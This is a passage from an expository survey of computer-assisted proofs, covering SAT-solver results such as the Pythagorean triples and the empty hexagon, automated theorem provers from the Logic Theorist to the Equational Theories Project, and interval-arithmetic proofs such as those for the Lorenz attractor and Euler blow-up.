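| Pythagorean triples (2016) | A split exists up to 7,824, but not up to 7,825. | 4 years | almost 200 terabytes |
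| Fifth Schur number (2017) | Five classes suffice up to 160, but not up to 161. | 14 years | over 2 petabytes |
| Keller's conjecture, dimension 7 (2020) | Two cubes always share a complete face. | 43 to 82 hours for each of three graphs | 224 gigabytes for the largest graph |
| Empty hexagon (2024) | 29 points can avoid one, but 30 cannot. | 2 years | checked while the solver ran |

The Erdős discrepancy problem, from the 1930s, concerns sequences of +1s and −1s. For any step d, one can add the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, keeping a running total. Paul Erdős conjectured that in every infinite sequence, for every bound C, some running total is larger than C or smaller than −C. The case C = 1 can be proved by trying to keep every total between −1 and 1. If the first term is +1, the second must be −1, so with d = 2 the fourth must be +1, and so on. These choices make the terms in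 positions 3, 6, 9 and 12 add up to −2.

For C = 2, an online collaboration of mathematicians called Polymath had found a sequence of 1,124 terms and doubted that a clever computer search could settle the question. Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, found a sequence of 1,160 terms and proved that none of 1,161 terms exists. They compared the size of their certificate to that of Wikipedia and admitted that people might hesitate to accept it as a proof. Later that year, in *Computer-Aided Proof of Erdős Discrepancy Properties*, they changed how the variables encode the running sums, which shrank the certificate to about a fifteenth of its size and cut the solver's running time from 21,500 seconds to about 800.

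The fifth Schur number extends the worked example to more classes. Issai Schur proved in 1917 that for any number of classes there is a largest n for which the numbers from 1 to n can be split without sums. This n is 1, 4, 13 and 44 for one to four classes. For five classes, Exoo found a split up to 160 in 1994, and Heule later proved that 161 is impossible. The five classes are interchangeable and can be named in 120 ways. To remove some of this symmetry, Heule puts 1 in the first class and 2 in the second. Two classes are not enough for the numbers from 1 to 5, so at least one of 3, 4 and 5 must be in another class, which Heule makes the third. The solver then had about ten million cases left. Checking the certificate took 36 processor-years, more than twice as long as finding it.

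Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1930 that however you fill n-dimensional space with unit cubes, two of them share a complete face. In the plane, any tiling with unit squares has two that share a whole side. Oskar Perron proved the conjecture up to dimension 6 in 1940, and John Mackey disproved it for dimensions 8 and above in 2002, leaving only dimension 7 open.

Earlier theorems had turned the question into one about a graph. In the smallest version, each vertex is a string of seven digits from 0 to 5. Two vertices are joined if they differ by exactly 3 in at least one position and also differ in a second position. A tiling that disproves the conjecture exists if and only if there are 128 vertices that are all joined to one another. The vertices fall into 128 groups with no joins inside a group, so such a set must contain exactly one vertex from each. Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues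 (2019) built on this earlier observation in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, so their variables only need to record the digits of the chosen vertices rather than represent every vertex of the graph. The formula has 39,424 variables and 200,320 clauses.

A solver with a general-purpose method of removing symmetries needs a few processor-years for this formula. Brakensiek and colleagues removed the symmetries with arguments specific to the problem. They showed by hand that three of the 128 vertices can be almost completely fixed. A program then cut 729 ways of filling in some further digits to 25, and after one more reduction there were 21,557 cases, which took 43 hours to solve. The hand argument relies on the conjecture being true in dimension 6 and is the only part of the symmetry removal that no machine checked. They also tested the translation in dimension 8 by filling in Mackey's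 counterexample, which the solver accepted.

Some newer programs remove symmetries during the search. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) describes one of them, SAT Modulo Symmetries, by Markus Kirchweger and Stefan Szeider. While the solver builds a graph, a second program tests whether renumbering the vertices would give a version that comes earlier in a fixed order. If so, it adds a clause that rules out the current version.

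### The hexagon and the gap before the formula

The last problem in the table is about points in the plane with no three on a line. Six of them form an empty hexagon if they are the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Mark Overmars had used local search to find a set of 29 points without an empty hexagon, and Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, proved that every set of 30 points has one. No number of points guarantees an empty heptagon, because Joseph Horton constructed arbitrarily large sets without one.

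A point's coordinates can take infinitely many values, so they cannot be encoded directly. Heule and Scheucher number the points from left to right and, for every three points, record only whether the third lies above or below the line through the first two. For 30 points, this takes 4,060 basic variables. These facts determine whether a point lies inside a triangle and whether a hexagon is convex and empty.

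Many combinations of values describe no real set of points. The formula excludes some of them, for instance by requiring that if c lies above the line ab and d lies above the line bc, then d lies above the line ac. It allows other impossible combinations, but the proof still holds because every real set of 30 points gives a combination that the formula allows. If none of the allowed combinations avoids an empty hexagon, no real set does.

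A certificate that a formula has no solution does not cover the reduction, which is the proof that the theorem holds if the formula has no solution. Checkers had made the solving very reliable, but people still had to take the reduction on trust, and for the hexagon it had only been sketched, with several gaps. In *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (2024), Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues filled the gaps and proved in Lean, a proof assistant, that 30 points without an empty hexagon would give a solution of the formula. One step, which Heule and Scheucher had left implicit and which was not trivial to prove, is that the above-or-below facts agree with ordinary geometry on whether a point lies inside a triangle. Subercaseaux and colleagues then generated the formula with an encoder they had verified, ran the solver for 17,300 processor-hours, and gave the certificate to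 a verified checker.

### Single cases and general theorems

Each of these results settles only one bound, one dimension or one number of classes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, the philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) use the Pythagorean triples problem as one of three examples of what they call brute-force search. They argue that such methods can decide only statements of low logical complexity.

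It is partly fair to call this brute force. Each learned clause ruled out a great many of the 10²³⁵⁵ splits at once, so the solver did not go through them all. But it used nothing about squares beyond the list of triples. Heule and colleagues themselves call such proofs "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

The Erdős discrepancy problem shows a limit of SAT solvers. A solver can settle the finite statement that every sequence of 1,161 terms breaks the bound 2. Erdős's conjecture covers every bound, so a solver would need infinitely many runs to prove it. Even the bound 3 is out of reach. Konev and Lisitsa found a sequence of 130,000 terms that stays within it, and the solvers struggled to get much further.

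Terence Tao proved the whole conjecture in 2015, the year after the computation. According to *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), his proof built on results of the Polymath project. Konev and Lisitsa had looked for hints in their certificate and found that steps d up to 358 are enough for the contradiction, although steps up to 387 could matter. They hoped this might help someone find a human proof, but Tao's proof took a different approach and does not use the computed bound. The complaint therefore holds in this case, although Tao's theorem does not replace the computation. It shows that sequences with bound 2 must be finite, but not that the longest has 1,160 terms.

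For Pythagorean triples, the computation proved that a limit exists as well as finding it. Schur's theorem guaranteed a fifth Schur number before anyone computed it, but no theorem guaranteed that two classes must eventually fail for Pythagorean triples. The question for three classes was still open when Heule and colleagues wrote. They suggest that a limit may exist for every number of classes, but that these limits may have only proofs like theirs, which might grow so fast that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove the general statement. If this speculation is right, waiting for a general proof would be a mistake.

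The computation also gives a partial explanation of why 7,825 is the limit. In every valid split up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one class, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. But

5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so 7,825 cannot go into either class. Anyone can follow that. Why those four numbers have to be where they are is a question that only the terabytes answer.

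Przybocki, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs*, reject the complaint on different grounds. They see running a solver as an early stage of discovery. The solver produces small examples, people or language models look for a pattern in them, and then someone proves that the pattern always holds. They found an infinite family of Ramsey graphs this way. They also cite earlier work in which solver data on pentagons led to a general construction with a proof by hand.

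Their argument is convincing for examples, which is what the patterns came from in both cases, but less convincing for proofs of impossibility. In one of the first cases, the solver also showed that no smaller graph of the kind exists. Przybocki and colleagues leave open whether this holds throughout the family.

People can learn from a proof of impossibility, as they did with the hexagon problem. The first formula had a long clause for every set of six points, which required at least one of the 20 triangles among them to contain a point. Heule and Scheucher noticed that the solver was deleting some of these triangles as unnecessary, and they worked out why. If the triangle formed by every second corner of a convex hexagon is empty, any points inside the hexagon must lie in the three outer triangles. Replacing the outer corner of each non-empty outer triangle with the point nearest to the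 inner triangle gives a smaller convex hexagon with nothing inside. So one empty triangle is enough to guarantee an empty hexagon, and the clause can omit the other 19. With this lemma, other improvements to the formula and a better way of splitting it, the estimated computing time fell from about 1,000 processor-years to about two.

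## Programs that search for proofs

A SAT solver can only settle statements that people have first reduced to a finite list of true/false variables. An automated theorem prover can start from axioms that cover infinitely many objects, and it searches for a chain of deductions from them to the theorem without following a person's plan.

### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built the Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon called the Logic Theory Machine in their 1956 report. They gave it five axioms about "or", "not" and "implies" from *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems that Whitehead and Russell derive from those axioms.

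The program worked backwards from the theorem and had three methods:

- Substitution: look for a known statement that turns into the goal when other expressions replace its letters.
- Detachment: look for a known statement of the form "A implies the goal", and make A the new goal.
- Chaining: if the goal is "A implies C", look for a known "A implies B", and make "B implies C" the new goal.

One of the theorems is "if p implies not-p, then not-p". *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so the theorem means "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". One of the axioms is "if A or A, then A", and putting not-p in place of A gives the theorem.

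These methods are rules of thumb, and the program failed to prove the other 14 theorems. Simon and Newell still predicted in 1958, in a passage that Dean and Naibo quote, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. The usual example of such a theorem dates from 1996.

### Resolution

John Alan Robinson's resolution rule of 1965 replaced a collection of methods with one. Like a SAT solver, it works on clauses, but these may contain variables that stand for any object. A program using the rule adds the negation of the goal to the axioms and looks for a contradiction.

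Suppose the goal is to show that 3 divides 60. Write x | y for "x divides y". There are four clauses:

1. not (x | y), or not (y | z), or x | z
2. 3 | 12
3. 12 | 60
4. not (3 | 60)

Clause 1 is the general rule that if x divides y and y divides z, then x divides z. Clause 4 is the denial of the goal. The program takes two clauses, one containing a condition and the other its denial, and chooses values for the variables that make the condition and its denial match. It then cancels both and joins what is left of the two clauses.

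- Clauses 4 and 1 match if x = 3 and z = 60. What remains is "not (3 | y), or not (y | 60)".
- This matches clause 2 if y = 12. What remains is "not (12 | 60)".
- Clause 3 cancels that, and nothing remains.

This leaves the empty clause, so the denial contradicts the axioms, and therefore 3 divides 60. The program left y open until clause 2 supplied the value 12, so it did not have to try every number for y.

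Jiang and colleagues explain that if the goal follows from the axioms, a resolution search that eventually processes every clause will reach a contradiction. If the goal does not follow, the search may never stop. Without clause 2, for example, the remaining clauses no longer prove that 3 divides 60, but the program can still combine clause 1 with a copy of itself to get a rule about chains of four numbers, then five, then six, without end. Someone watching the program can't tell whether it is about to find a proof or no proof exists.

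### Keeping the list of formulas short

Even when a proof exists, the program may run out of time or memory before finding it. If every pair of formulas yields a new one, ten formulas form 45 pairs, which brings the total to 55 formulas. Those form 1,485 pairs, and the next round has more than a million. Programmers use several methods to slow this growth.

The simplest way to choose which formulas to work on is by weight, the number of symbols in each. The program works on the lightest formulas first and discards any above a set limit. Every few steps it also takes the oldest formula, whatever its weight. The limit removes Robinson's guarantee that the program will eventually find a proof if one exists, since the only proof may need a formula that the program has discarded.

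Rewriting is another way to control the search. Once the program has derived x + 0 = x, it replaces every expression of the form x + 0 with x. Both a + 0 = b and (a + 0) + 0 = b then become a = b, and the program needs to keep only one copy. This works only for an equation with a simpler side. The commutative law x + y = y + x has no simpler side, so a program that used it for rewriting would swap the two terms back and forth forever.

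Most of algebra concerns equations, and for these provers have a more direct rule than resolution: match an expression inside one formula with one side of an equation, and put the other side in its place. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, print a short proof of this kind by Vampire, a widely used prover. Write x ◇ y for some operation that combines two elements, about which nothing is known except that

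x = y ◇ ((z ◇ w) ◇ (y ◇ x))

for all x, y, z and w. The right-hand side is a product of two elements, so every element is a product. Vampire exploited this by matching the z ◇ w in the middle with the whole right-hand side of a second copy of the law. That side equals a single letter, so the law becomes

x = y ◇ (z ◇ (y ◇ x)),

which was the theorem to be proved.

The choice of settings can matter more than the speed of the computer. Bolan and colleagues describe a harder proof that took Prover9 several hours with general settings and 0.2 seconds with well-chosen ones. They found those settings only after they had the proof.

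### The Robbins problem

A Boolean algebra is a system that obeys the laws of "or" and "not", or equally those of sets. Let x + y be the set of everything in x or y or both, and n(x) the set of everything outside x. In 1933, Edward Huntington showed that three axioms are enough to derive all the laws. Two say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference, and the third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

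For sets, this says that x consists of the part of x outside y and the part inside y. Herbert Robbins proposed a shorter equation to replace it:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Sets also obey Robbins's equation. Systems that satisfy it and the two laws about sums are now called Robbins algebras, and the question was whether they are all Boolean. Huntington and Robbins could not prove that they are, and neither could Alfred Tarski or the students he gave the problem to.

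The account in McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, gives much of the credit for progress to Steve Winker, who learned of the problem in 1979. Larry Wos, who worked on theorem provers at Argonne National Laboratory, suggested looking for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Some are easy. Suppose that n(n(x)) = x for every x. Applying n to both sides of Robbins's equation gives

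n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) = n(x),

and putting n(x) in place of x turns this into Huntington's equation.

Winker found much weaker conditions by hand, helped by what theorem provers had turned up. They form a chain, in which each lemma relies on the one before:

1. If some element C satisfies C + C = C, the algebra is Boolean.
2. If some C and D satisfy C + D = C, the algebra is Boolean.
3. If some C and D satisfy n(C + D) = n(C), the algebra is Boolean.

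The second lemma implies that every finite Robbins algebra is Boolean. In a finite algebra the sums x, x + x, x + x + x and so on must eventually repeat, so some sum C stays the same when another sum D is added to it. Any counterexample to Robbins's conjecture therefore had to be infinite, and no search through finite tables could have found one.

William McCune's program EQP proved the remaining step on 10 October 1996. McCune gave it Robbins's equation and the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x), which negates the condition in Winker's third lemma. After about eight days on one processor, using about 30 megabytes of memory, it derived a contradiction. Every Robbins algebra therefore contains elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C), and so is Boolean by Winker's lemma.

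EQP had two advantages over earlier provers. McCune had built the laws about sums into its matching routine, so it treated all arrangements of a sum as the same expression. A sum of five different terms has 1,680 arrangements, counting order and brackets, and a prover without this feature might derive many of them separately. EQP also skipped replacements that had been proved unnecessary, namely those inside expressions that earlier matches had brought in. McCune set the weight limit at 70, whereas Robbins's equation has 12 symbols.

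EQP could not write out its proof in a form that a simple program could check, so McCune used the proof to guide another prover, Otter, to the same theorem. A small checking program then confirmed each step of Otter's version. The precaution was sensible, since a year later EQP made an invalid inference in another run, which McCune traced to a bug in the matching routine. After the repair, the Robbins search ran exactly as before.

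### What people learned from the Robbins proof

The proof soon became shorter. On the web page for his journal article *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, McCune reports a later search that reached the condition C + D = C directly, so the third lemma was no longer needed. The search also proved Huntington's equation without any of Winker's lemmas. The lemmas had given the program an easier target and let it stop earlier, but it could have found a proof without them. In *Robbins Algebra* (2002), Veroff replaced the sequence of proofs with a single derivation of Huntington's equation. In *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (2001), Grabowski formalized a restructured version in the proof assistant Mizar.

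These versions leave no doubt about the theorem, but each is still a chain of substitutions. A reader can check every line without finding a concept that would lead them to expect the conclusion. Winker's lemmas come closer to an explanation because they show that a weak extra condition is enough to make a Robbins algebra Boolean.

Gina Kolata wrote in the New York Times that the proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it", whereas Liu classes it as exhaustive symbolic search, and Dean and Naibo as brute force. The search was not exhaustive, since EQP discarded every equation above its weight limit, but otherwise these descriptions fit the program better than Kolata's. EQP applied the same few rules to this problem as to any other, and the ingenuity lay in Winker's lemmas and McCune's design.

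### Twenty-two million questions

In September 2024, Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project, which used provers on a far larger scale. It studied magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one and need not obey any rule. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The goal was to determine, for each ordered pair of different laws, whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. More than fifty contributors had answered all 22,028,942 of these questions by April 2025.

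If one law implies another, a finite chain of substitutions always proves it. To show that one law does not imply another, one needs a magma that obeys the first and breaks the second. In *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), on the blog What's new, Tao gives the example of whether x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w implies x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. It does not. Take five elements 0, a, b, p and q, let a ◇ a = p and p ◇ b = q, and let every other product be 0. Both sides of the first law are then always 0, but when x = y = a and z = b, the left side of the second law is 0 and the right side is q.

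A computer can look for such tables by brute force. There are about 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements, and the project tested them all in 165 processor-hours.

| Answer | How the project settled it | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A table with at most four elements, from a list of 524 | 13,632,566 | 61.9% |
| No | Larger or infinite magmas, and arguments from the form of the laws | 222,791 | 1.0% |
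| Yes | 10,657 direct proofs, and general rules for the rest | 8,178,279 | 37.1% |

The counts include the 4,694 trivial cases in which a law implies itself. By these counts, the small tables account for 98.4% of the false implications, although Bolan and colleagues report 96.3%.

The last row refers to two general rules. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If A implies B, then the mirror image of A implies the mirror image of B, where mirroring turns every x ◇ y into y ◇ x. With these rules, 10,657 proofs were enough to establish more than eight million implications. Elementary substitutions gave about 15,000 implications, and the first rule yielded some four million more from these. Automated provers handled the rest. They could have handled all of them, since Prover9 can prove every true implication on the list, nearly always with a weight limit of 25.

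### The last one per cent

There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements, too many to test, so the contributors looked for magmas with a formula. One type uses arithmetic with remainders. Let x ◇ y be the remainder of x + 7y on division by 11. This magma obeys

x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y),

because the right-hand side works out to 56x + 22y, which leaves the same remainder as x. But x ◇ x is 8x, so the magma breaks the law x = x ◇ x. Apart from the trivial magma with one element, no magma with fewer than seven elements obeys the longer law, and the brute-force search had no chance of finding one.

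Sometimes only an infinite magma will do. On the whole numbers, positive and negative, let x ◇ y = 2x − ⌊y/2⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This obeys

x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z)

and breaks x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x, as one can see by putting x = 1, which gives 0 on the right. No finite magma can do this. The law says that multiplying by z on the right, by y on the left, and then by each again brings x back to itself. On a finite set, both multiplications must then be reversible, so starting with the other multiplication also brings x back. Setting all the letters equal gives the second law. The project found 820 implications that hold for all finite magmas but fail for some infinite one.

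For many difficult cases the contributors built an infinite table entry by entry. They began with a few entries that already broke the target law. Whenever a product was missing, they made it a new element and filled in whatever the other law then required. This fails if the law requires two values for one entry. Under the law x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)), for example, if two different elements u and v satisfied u ◇ y = v ◇ y = w, then y ◇ (y ◇ w) would have to equal both u and v. So the construction needs a rule that forbids this, and perhaps further rules to ensure that it always holds. Provers helped to find and test the rules. People checking the cases by hand often missed some, and the proof assistant Lean exposed the gaps.

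About two dozen cases each needed their own construction. The hardest was showing that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). This took several months, and the Lean proof is more than 4,000 lines long.

The project also considered finite magmas alone, which left one question open: must a finite magma that obeys x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) also obey x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x? It was still unanswered in March 2026, according to *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026). The contributors expect a counterexample. At times they seemed to have a proof that none exists, but they had left out "for all" in one part of a formula. This gave Prover9 a stronger assumption than they intended, from which it correctly derived a conclusion.

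### Language models in the project

Language models contributed little. They wrote early code for the project's web tools and completed lines of Lean. ChatGPT once guessed a set of replacement rules for the law x ◇ y = x ◇ ((y ◇ y) ◇ z). If the law makes two expressions equal, the rules reduce both to the same final form. The contributors verified the guess, which settled every implication from that law. On the difficult cases, Bolan and colleagues found that language models offered nothing useful beyond what people had already proposed.

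Part of the reason is timing, since people did most of the work in 2024, and another part is cost. Tao notes at the start of *Employing the newest AI tools* (Brox, 2025) that conventional provers were far cheaper and already handled the overwhelming majority of what advanced AI tools could do. Alex Meiburg reports in the same discussion that several people had tried the AI prover Aristotle on the open finite question without success.

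Predicting an answer was much easier than proving it. A small neural network trained on 60% of the implications correctly answered 99.7% of a separate test set. At that rate it would get about 66,000 of the whole list wrong, and nothing would show which ones.

### Short axioms and long definitions

Provers do best when the axioms are few and short. The project had shown that no finite magma with more than one element obeys either of a certain pair of mirror-image laws with five operations, but had left open whether an infinite one does. *ALPS* (2026) reports that Vampire settled the question in eight seconds. Vampire assumed one of the laws and the existence of two different elements, then derived consequences until there was nothing new to derive. It reached no contradiction, and because its search discarded nothing essential, this proves that some magma with at least two elements obeys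 the law. By the project's earlier result, that magma must be infinite.

Such problems become much harder as the laws grow. The contributors also looked for single laws with eight operations that characterize division in a group, a structure in which every element has an inverse. They filtered some 298 million laws with up to eight operations down to 213 candidates. Prover9 proved that 179 of them work. For 13, runs of up to ten hours found neither a proof nor a counterexample, even for finite magmas. Some of the proofs took twenty times as long as Prover9 needed for all eight million true implications in the main project.

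Most of mathematics is different. A theorem about continuous functions or elliptic curves depends on many layers of definitions. If a prover expands the definitions, the formulas become heavy, and the weight rule sends them to the back of the queue. If it leaves them unexpanded, it needs many lemmas about them, and every lemma can combine with every other.

Whole numbers bring a further difficulty, induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. In the language these provers use, induction is an infinite list of axioms, one for each property, and the program would have to guess the right property. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs a similar guess, because it uses a number that appears nowhere in the statement, one more than the product of the primes on a list. Provers of this kind have settled open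 questions mostly in algebra and logic, where all the axioms can fit on a page.

In other fields, people use provers for the small steps of a proof they have planned themselves. Sledgehammer, part of the proof assistant Isabelle, picks facts from the library that seem relevant to a step, passes them to outside provers and tries to rebuild in Isabelle any proof they find. Since about 2016, researchers have also trained neural networks to pick the facts.

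## Proofs that rest on numerical computation

The provers in the previous section manipulate formulas without needing numerical values such as that of π. But many theorems in analysis, the mathematics of continuous change, can be reduced to proving an inequality between two numbers or the existence of a solution to a differential equation. Computers estimate these numbers and solutions well, but they round their results.

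### Why ordinary rounding proves nothing

Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions, typically keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds after every operation. In 1988, Siegfried Rump published a formula that shows how badly this can go:

333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b)

For a = 77,617 and b = 33,096, an IBM mainframe evaluated Rump's expression as about 1.1726 at three levels of precision, the highest of which kept more than 30 digits. The true value is about −0.8274. Rump had chosen the numbers so that a² = 5.5b² + 1, which makes all the large terms cancel and leaves a/(2b) − 2. Some of those terms are near 8 × 10³⁶, so the −2 was lost in rounding. Repeating a calculation with more digits is a sensible test, but it did not reveal the error here.

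Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the difference is [a − d, b − c]. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. After each operation, the program rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value always lies between them.

One example is solving x³ − 2x − 5 = 0, the equation Newton used to illustrate his method for finding roots, on a computer that keeps only three significant digits.

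| Quantity | At x = 2.09 | At x = 2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | [4.36, 4.37] | [4.41, 4.41] |
| x³ | [9.11, 9.14] | [9.26, 9.27] |
| x³ − 2x | [4.93, 4.96] | [5.06, 5.07] |
| x³ − 2x − 5 | [−0.07, −0.04] | [0.06, 0.07] |

The expression is certainly negative at 2.09 and positive at 2.10. Since it is continuous, it has a root between them. Applying the same rules to the whole interval shows that the slope 3x² − 2 lies in [11.0, 11.3] for every x from 2.09 to 2.10, so the expression is increasing and has only one root there. Three digits were enough for this proof, even though 30 digits gave a false answer for Rump's formula. Interval arithmetic would have returned a correct interval for that formula, but one too wide to be useful.

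### Overestimation and subdivision

The bounds can be much wider than necessary, because the program treats each occurrence of a variable as if it varied independently. If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x comes out as [−1, 1] instead of 0, and x(1 − x) comes out as [0, 1], although its largest value is 1/4.

Cutting the interval into smaller pieces gives a tighter bound. With 10 equal pieces, the largest upper bound for x(1 − x) on any piece is 0.30, and with 100 pieces it is 0.255. A program can therefore prove that x(1 − x) is always below 0.26. It can't prove in this way that the maximum is exactly 1/4, since the bound stays slightly above 1/4 however many pieces there are. Inequalities that become equalities at some point need some algebra near that point.

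Subdivision takes far more computation with more variables, since cutting the range of each of six variables into 100 pieces makes 10¹² boxes. Programs therefore cut finely only where the bounds are too loose, and they often bound a function's slopes as well as its values. Joseph Myers describes a case that did not use interval arithmetic in a 2020 post in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of discussions among users of the proof assistant Lean. To prove a result in graph theory, Myers had to show that a complicated function of two variables is positive, and did so with numerical bounds on the function and its derivatives in 80 regions. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture also relies on many inequalities in several variables.

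### From an approximate solution to a true one

The unknown in a differential equation is a function, so bounds on a few numbers are not enough. The equation y′ = 1 + y², with y = 0 at x = 0, shows how proofs deal with this on a small scale. It requires the slope of y at each point to be 1 plus the square of the value of y there.

1. Find an approximate solution by any means. Here x + x³/3 will do, for x from 0 to 1/2.
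2. Rewrite the equation as an operation that leaves a true solution unchanged. Given any function y, let T(y) be the function whose value at x is the area under 1 + y² from 0 to x. A function with T(y) = y solves the equation, and mathematicians call it a fixed point of T.
3. Bound the error of the approximation. Applying T to x + x³/3 moves it by at most 0.0043.
4. Bound the effect of T on nearby functions. For any two functions within 0.01 of the approximation, T reduces the largest gap between them to at most 0.552 of what it was.
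5. Combine the bounds. T moves every function in this neighbourhood to another one in it, because 0.552 × 0.01 + 0.0043 is about 0.0098, which is less than 0.01.

A theorem that Stefan Banach published in 1922 then implies that T has exactly one fixed point in the neighbourhood, so a true solution lies within 0.01 of the approximation. That solution is tan x, which equals 0.5463 at x = 1/2, where the approximation gives 0.5417.

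In serious applications, the natural operation usually does not bring functions closer together, so people replace it with a version of Newton's method that has the same fixed points. A function also has infinitely many coefficients, so the program puts an interval around each of the first few dozen or few thousand and uses a single bound for the rest.

Only the bounds need rigorous arithmetic. The approximation in the first step may come from an ordinary simulation, a neural network or a guess, because the later steps would fail if it were bad.

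### Lanford and the Feigenbaum constant

Oscar Lanford's proof of the Feigenbaum conjectures, published in 1982, was one of the first major proofs to rest on numerical computation. The conjectures concern maps such as x → rx(1 − x), applied repeatedly. For r slightly below 3, the values settle down to a single number. Above 3 they alternate between two numbers, above about 3.4495 they cycle through four, above 3.5441 through eight, and above 3.5644 through sixteen. The gaps between these thresholds shrink by a factor of 4.75, then 4.66, and the factors approach 4.6692. In the 1970s Mitchell Feigenbaum found the same limit for different maps with a single smooth hump.

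Feigenbaum's explanation was that doing such a map twice and magnifying the result gives nearly the same map again. That suggests looking for a function g that reproduces itself exactly:

g(x) = g(g(λx))/λ, with g(0) = 1 and λ = g(1) ≈ −0.3995.

Nobody had proved that such a function exists. Lanford took a polynomial that almost satisfies the equation, bounded its error by computer, and used a Newton-like operation to prove that a true g lies nearby. With further bounds, he showed that when a map close to g is applied twice and magnified, its deviation from g grows by a factor of about 4.6692 in one direction and shrinks in all others. Different maps have the same constant because their differences in the other directions die away.

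In 1999, Mikhail Lyubich published a proof that does not need a computer. It gives more insight, but people had already known for 17 years that the theorem was true.

### Tucker and the Lorenz attractor

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied three equations, a drastic simplification of air rising and sinking as it is heated from below:

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = 28x − y − xz, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

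When plotted, solutions of the Lorenz equations trace two wings and switch between them with no apparent pattern. But a simulation covers only a finite time, and rounding errors soon make it drift away from the true solution, so the plots could not rule out that nearly every path eventually settles into a very long loop. Stephen Smale included the question in a list of problems for the twenty-first century. Warwick Tucker announced a proof that the attractor is chaotic in 1999 and published a full account in 2002.

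Tucker had to turn a claim about infinite time into a finite check. Almost every path near the Lorenz attractor crosses the horizontal plane z = 27 repeatedly, so he could study a single trip from the plane back to itself. His program covered a region of the plane with small rectangles and followed each one with interval bounds until it returned. It verified that every rectangle returns inside the region, and that the flow stretches the distance between neighbouring paths enough to keep separating them. Since each landing point is in the region, the same bounds apply to every later trip.

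Following a rectangle is harder than following a point. If a square turns by 45 degrees and the program encloses it in a new upright square, the new square is about 1.41 times as wide. After eight such steps the original square is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. Interval methods therefore need carefully chosen box shapes, and Tucker's program also split a rectangle whenever it grew too large.

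Another obstacle is the origin, where the flow stops. Paths that pass very close to it take arbitrarily long to get away, so following them step by step might never end. Inside a small cube around the origin, Tucker changed coordinates to make the flow almost linear, which gives a formula for where each path leaves the cube, with a bound on the error. A few paths run into the origin and never return, and the proof has to allow for them.

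All the conditions the program verified are strict inequalities, so they still hold if the constants 10, 28 and 8/3 change slightly. This makes the theorem more useful than one that held only for those exact values, which no real system would match.

### Blow-up in the Euler equations

The solution tan x of the small equation above becomes infinite as x approaches π/2, although nothing in the equation is infinite. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. A famous question is whether it can happen in solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, or of the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction.

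In 2014 Guo Luo and Thomas Hou simulated a fluid that spins in opposite directions in the two halves of a cylinder. The local rotation at a ring on the wall grew by a factor of more than 100 million before the simulation had to stop. However, a computer can't follow a quantity to infinity, and growth that looks unstoppable may still level off.

Rescaling gets around this. As x approaches π/2, tan x grows without bound, but its product with the distance to π/2 tends to 1. At x = 1.5, for example, tan x is 14.1, the distance is 0.0708, and their product is 0.998. After suitable rescaling, a quantity that blows up approaches a finite profile, which a computer can study in detail.

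Jiajie Chen and Hou used this in a two-part proof, posted in 2022 and 2023, that Luo and Hou's fluid blows up from smooth starting conditions. They computed an approximate profile and rigorously bounded its error. They then showed that a flow that starts close enough to the profile stays close to it in the rescaled quantities, so it must blow up in the original ones. Small disturbances can take infinitely many forms, so a computer cannot list them all. Chen and Hou controlled most of them with hand estimates and used computations with rigorous error bounds for the finite number of directions that remained.

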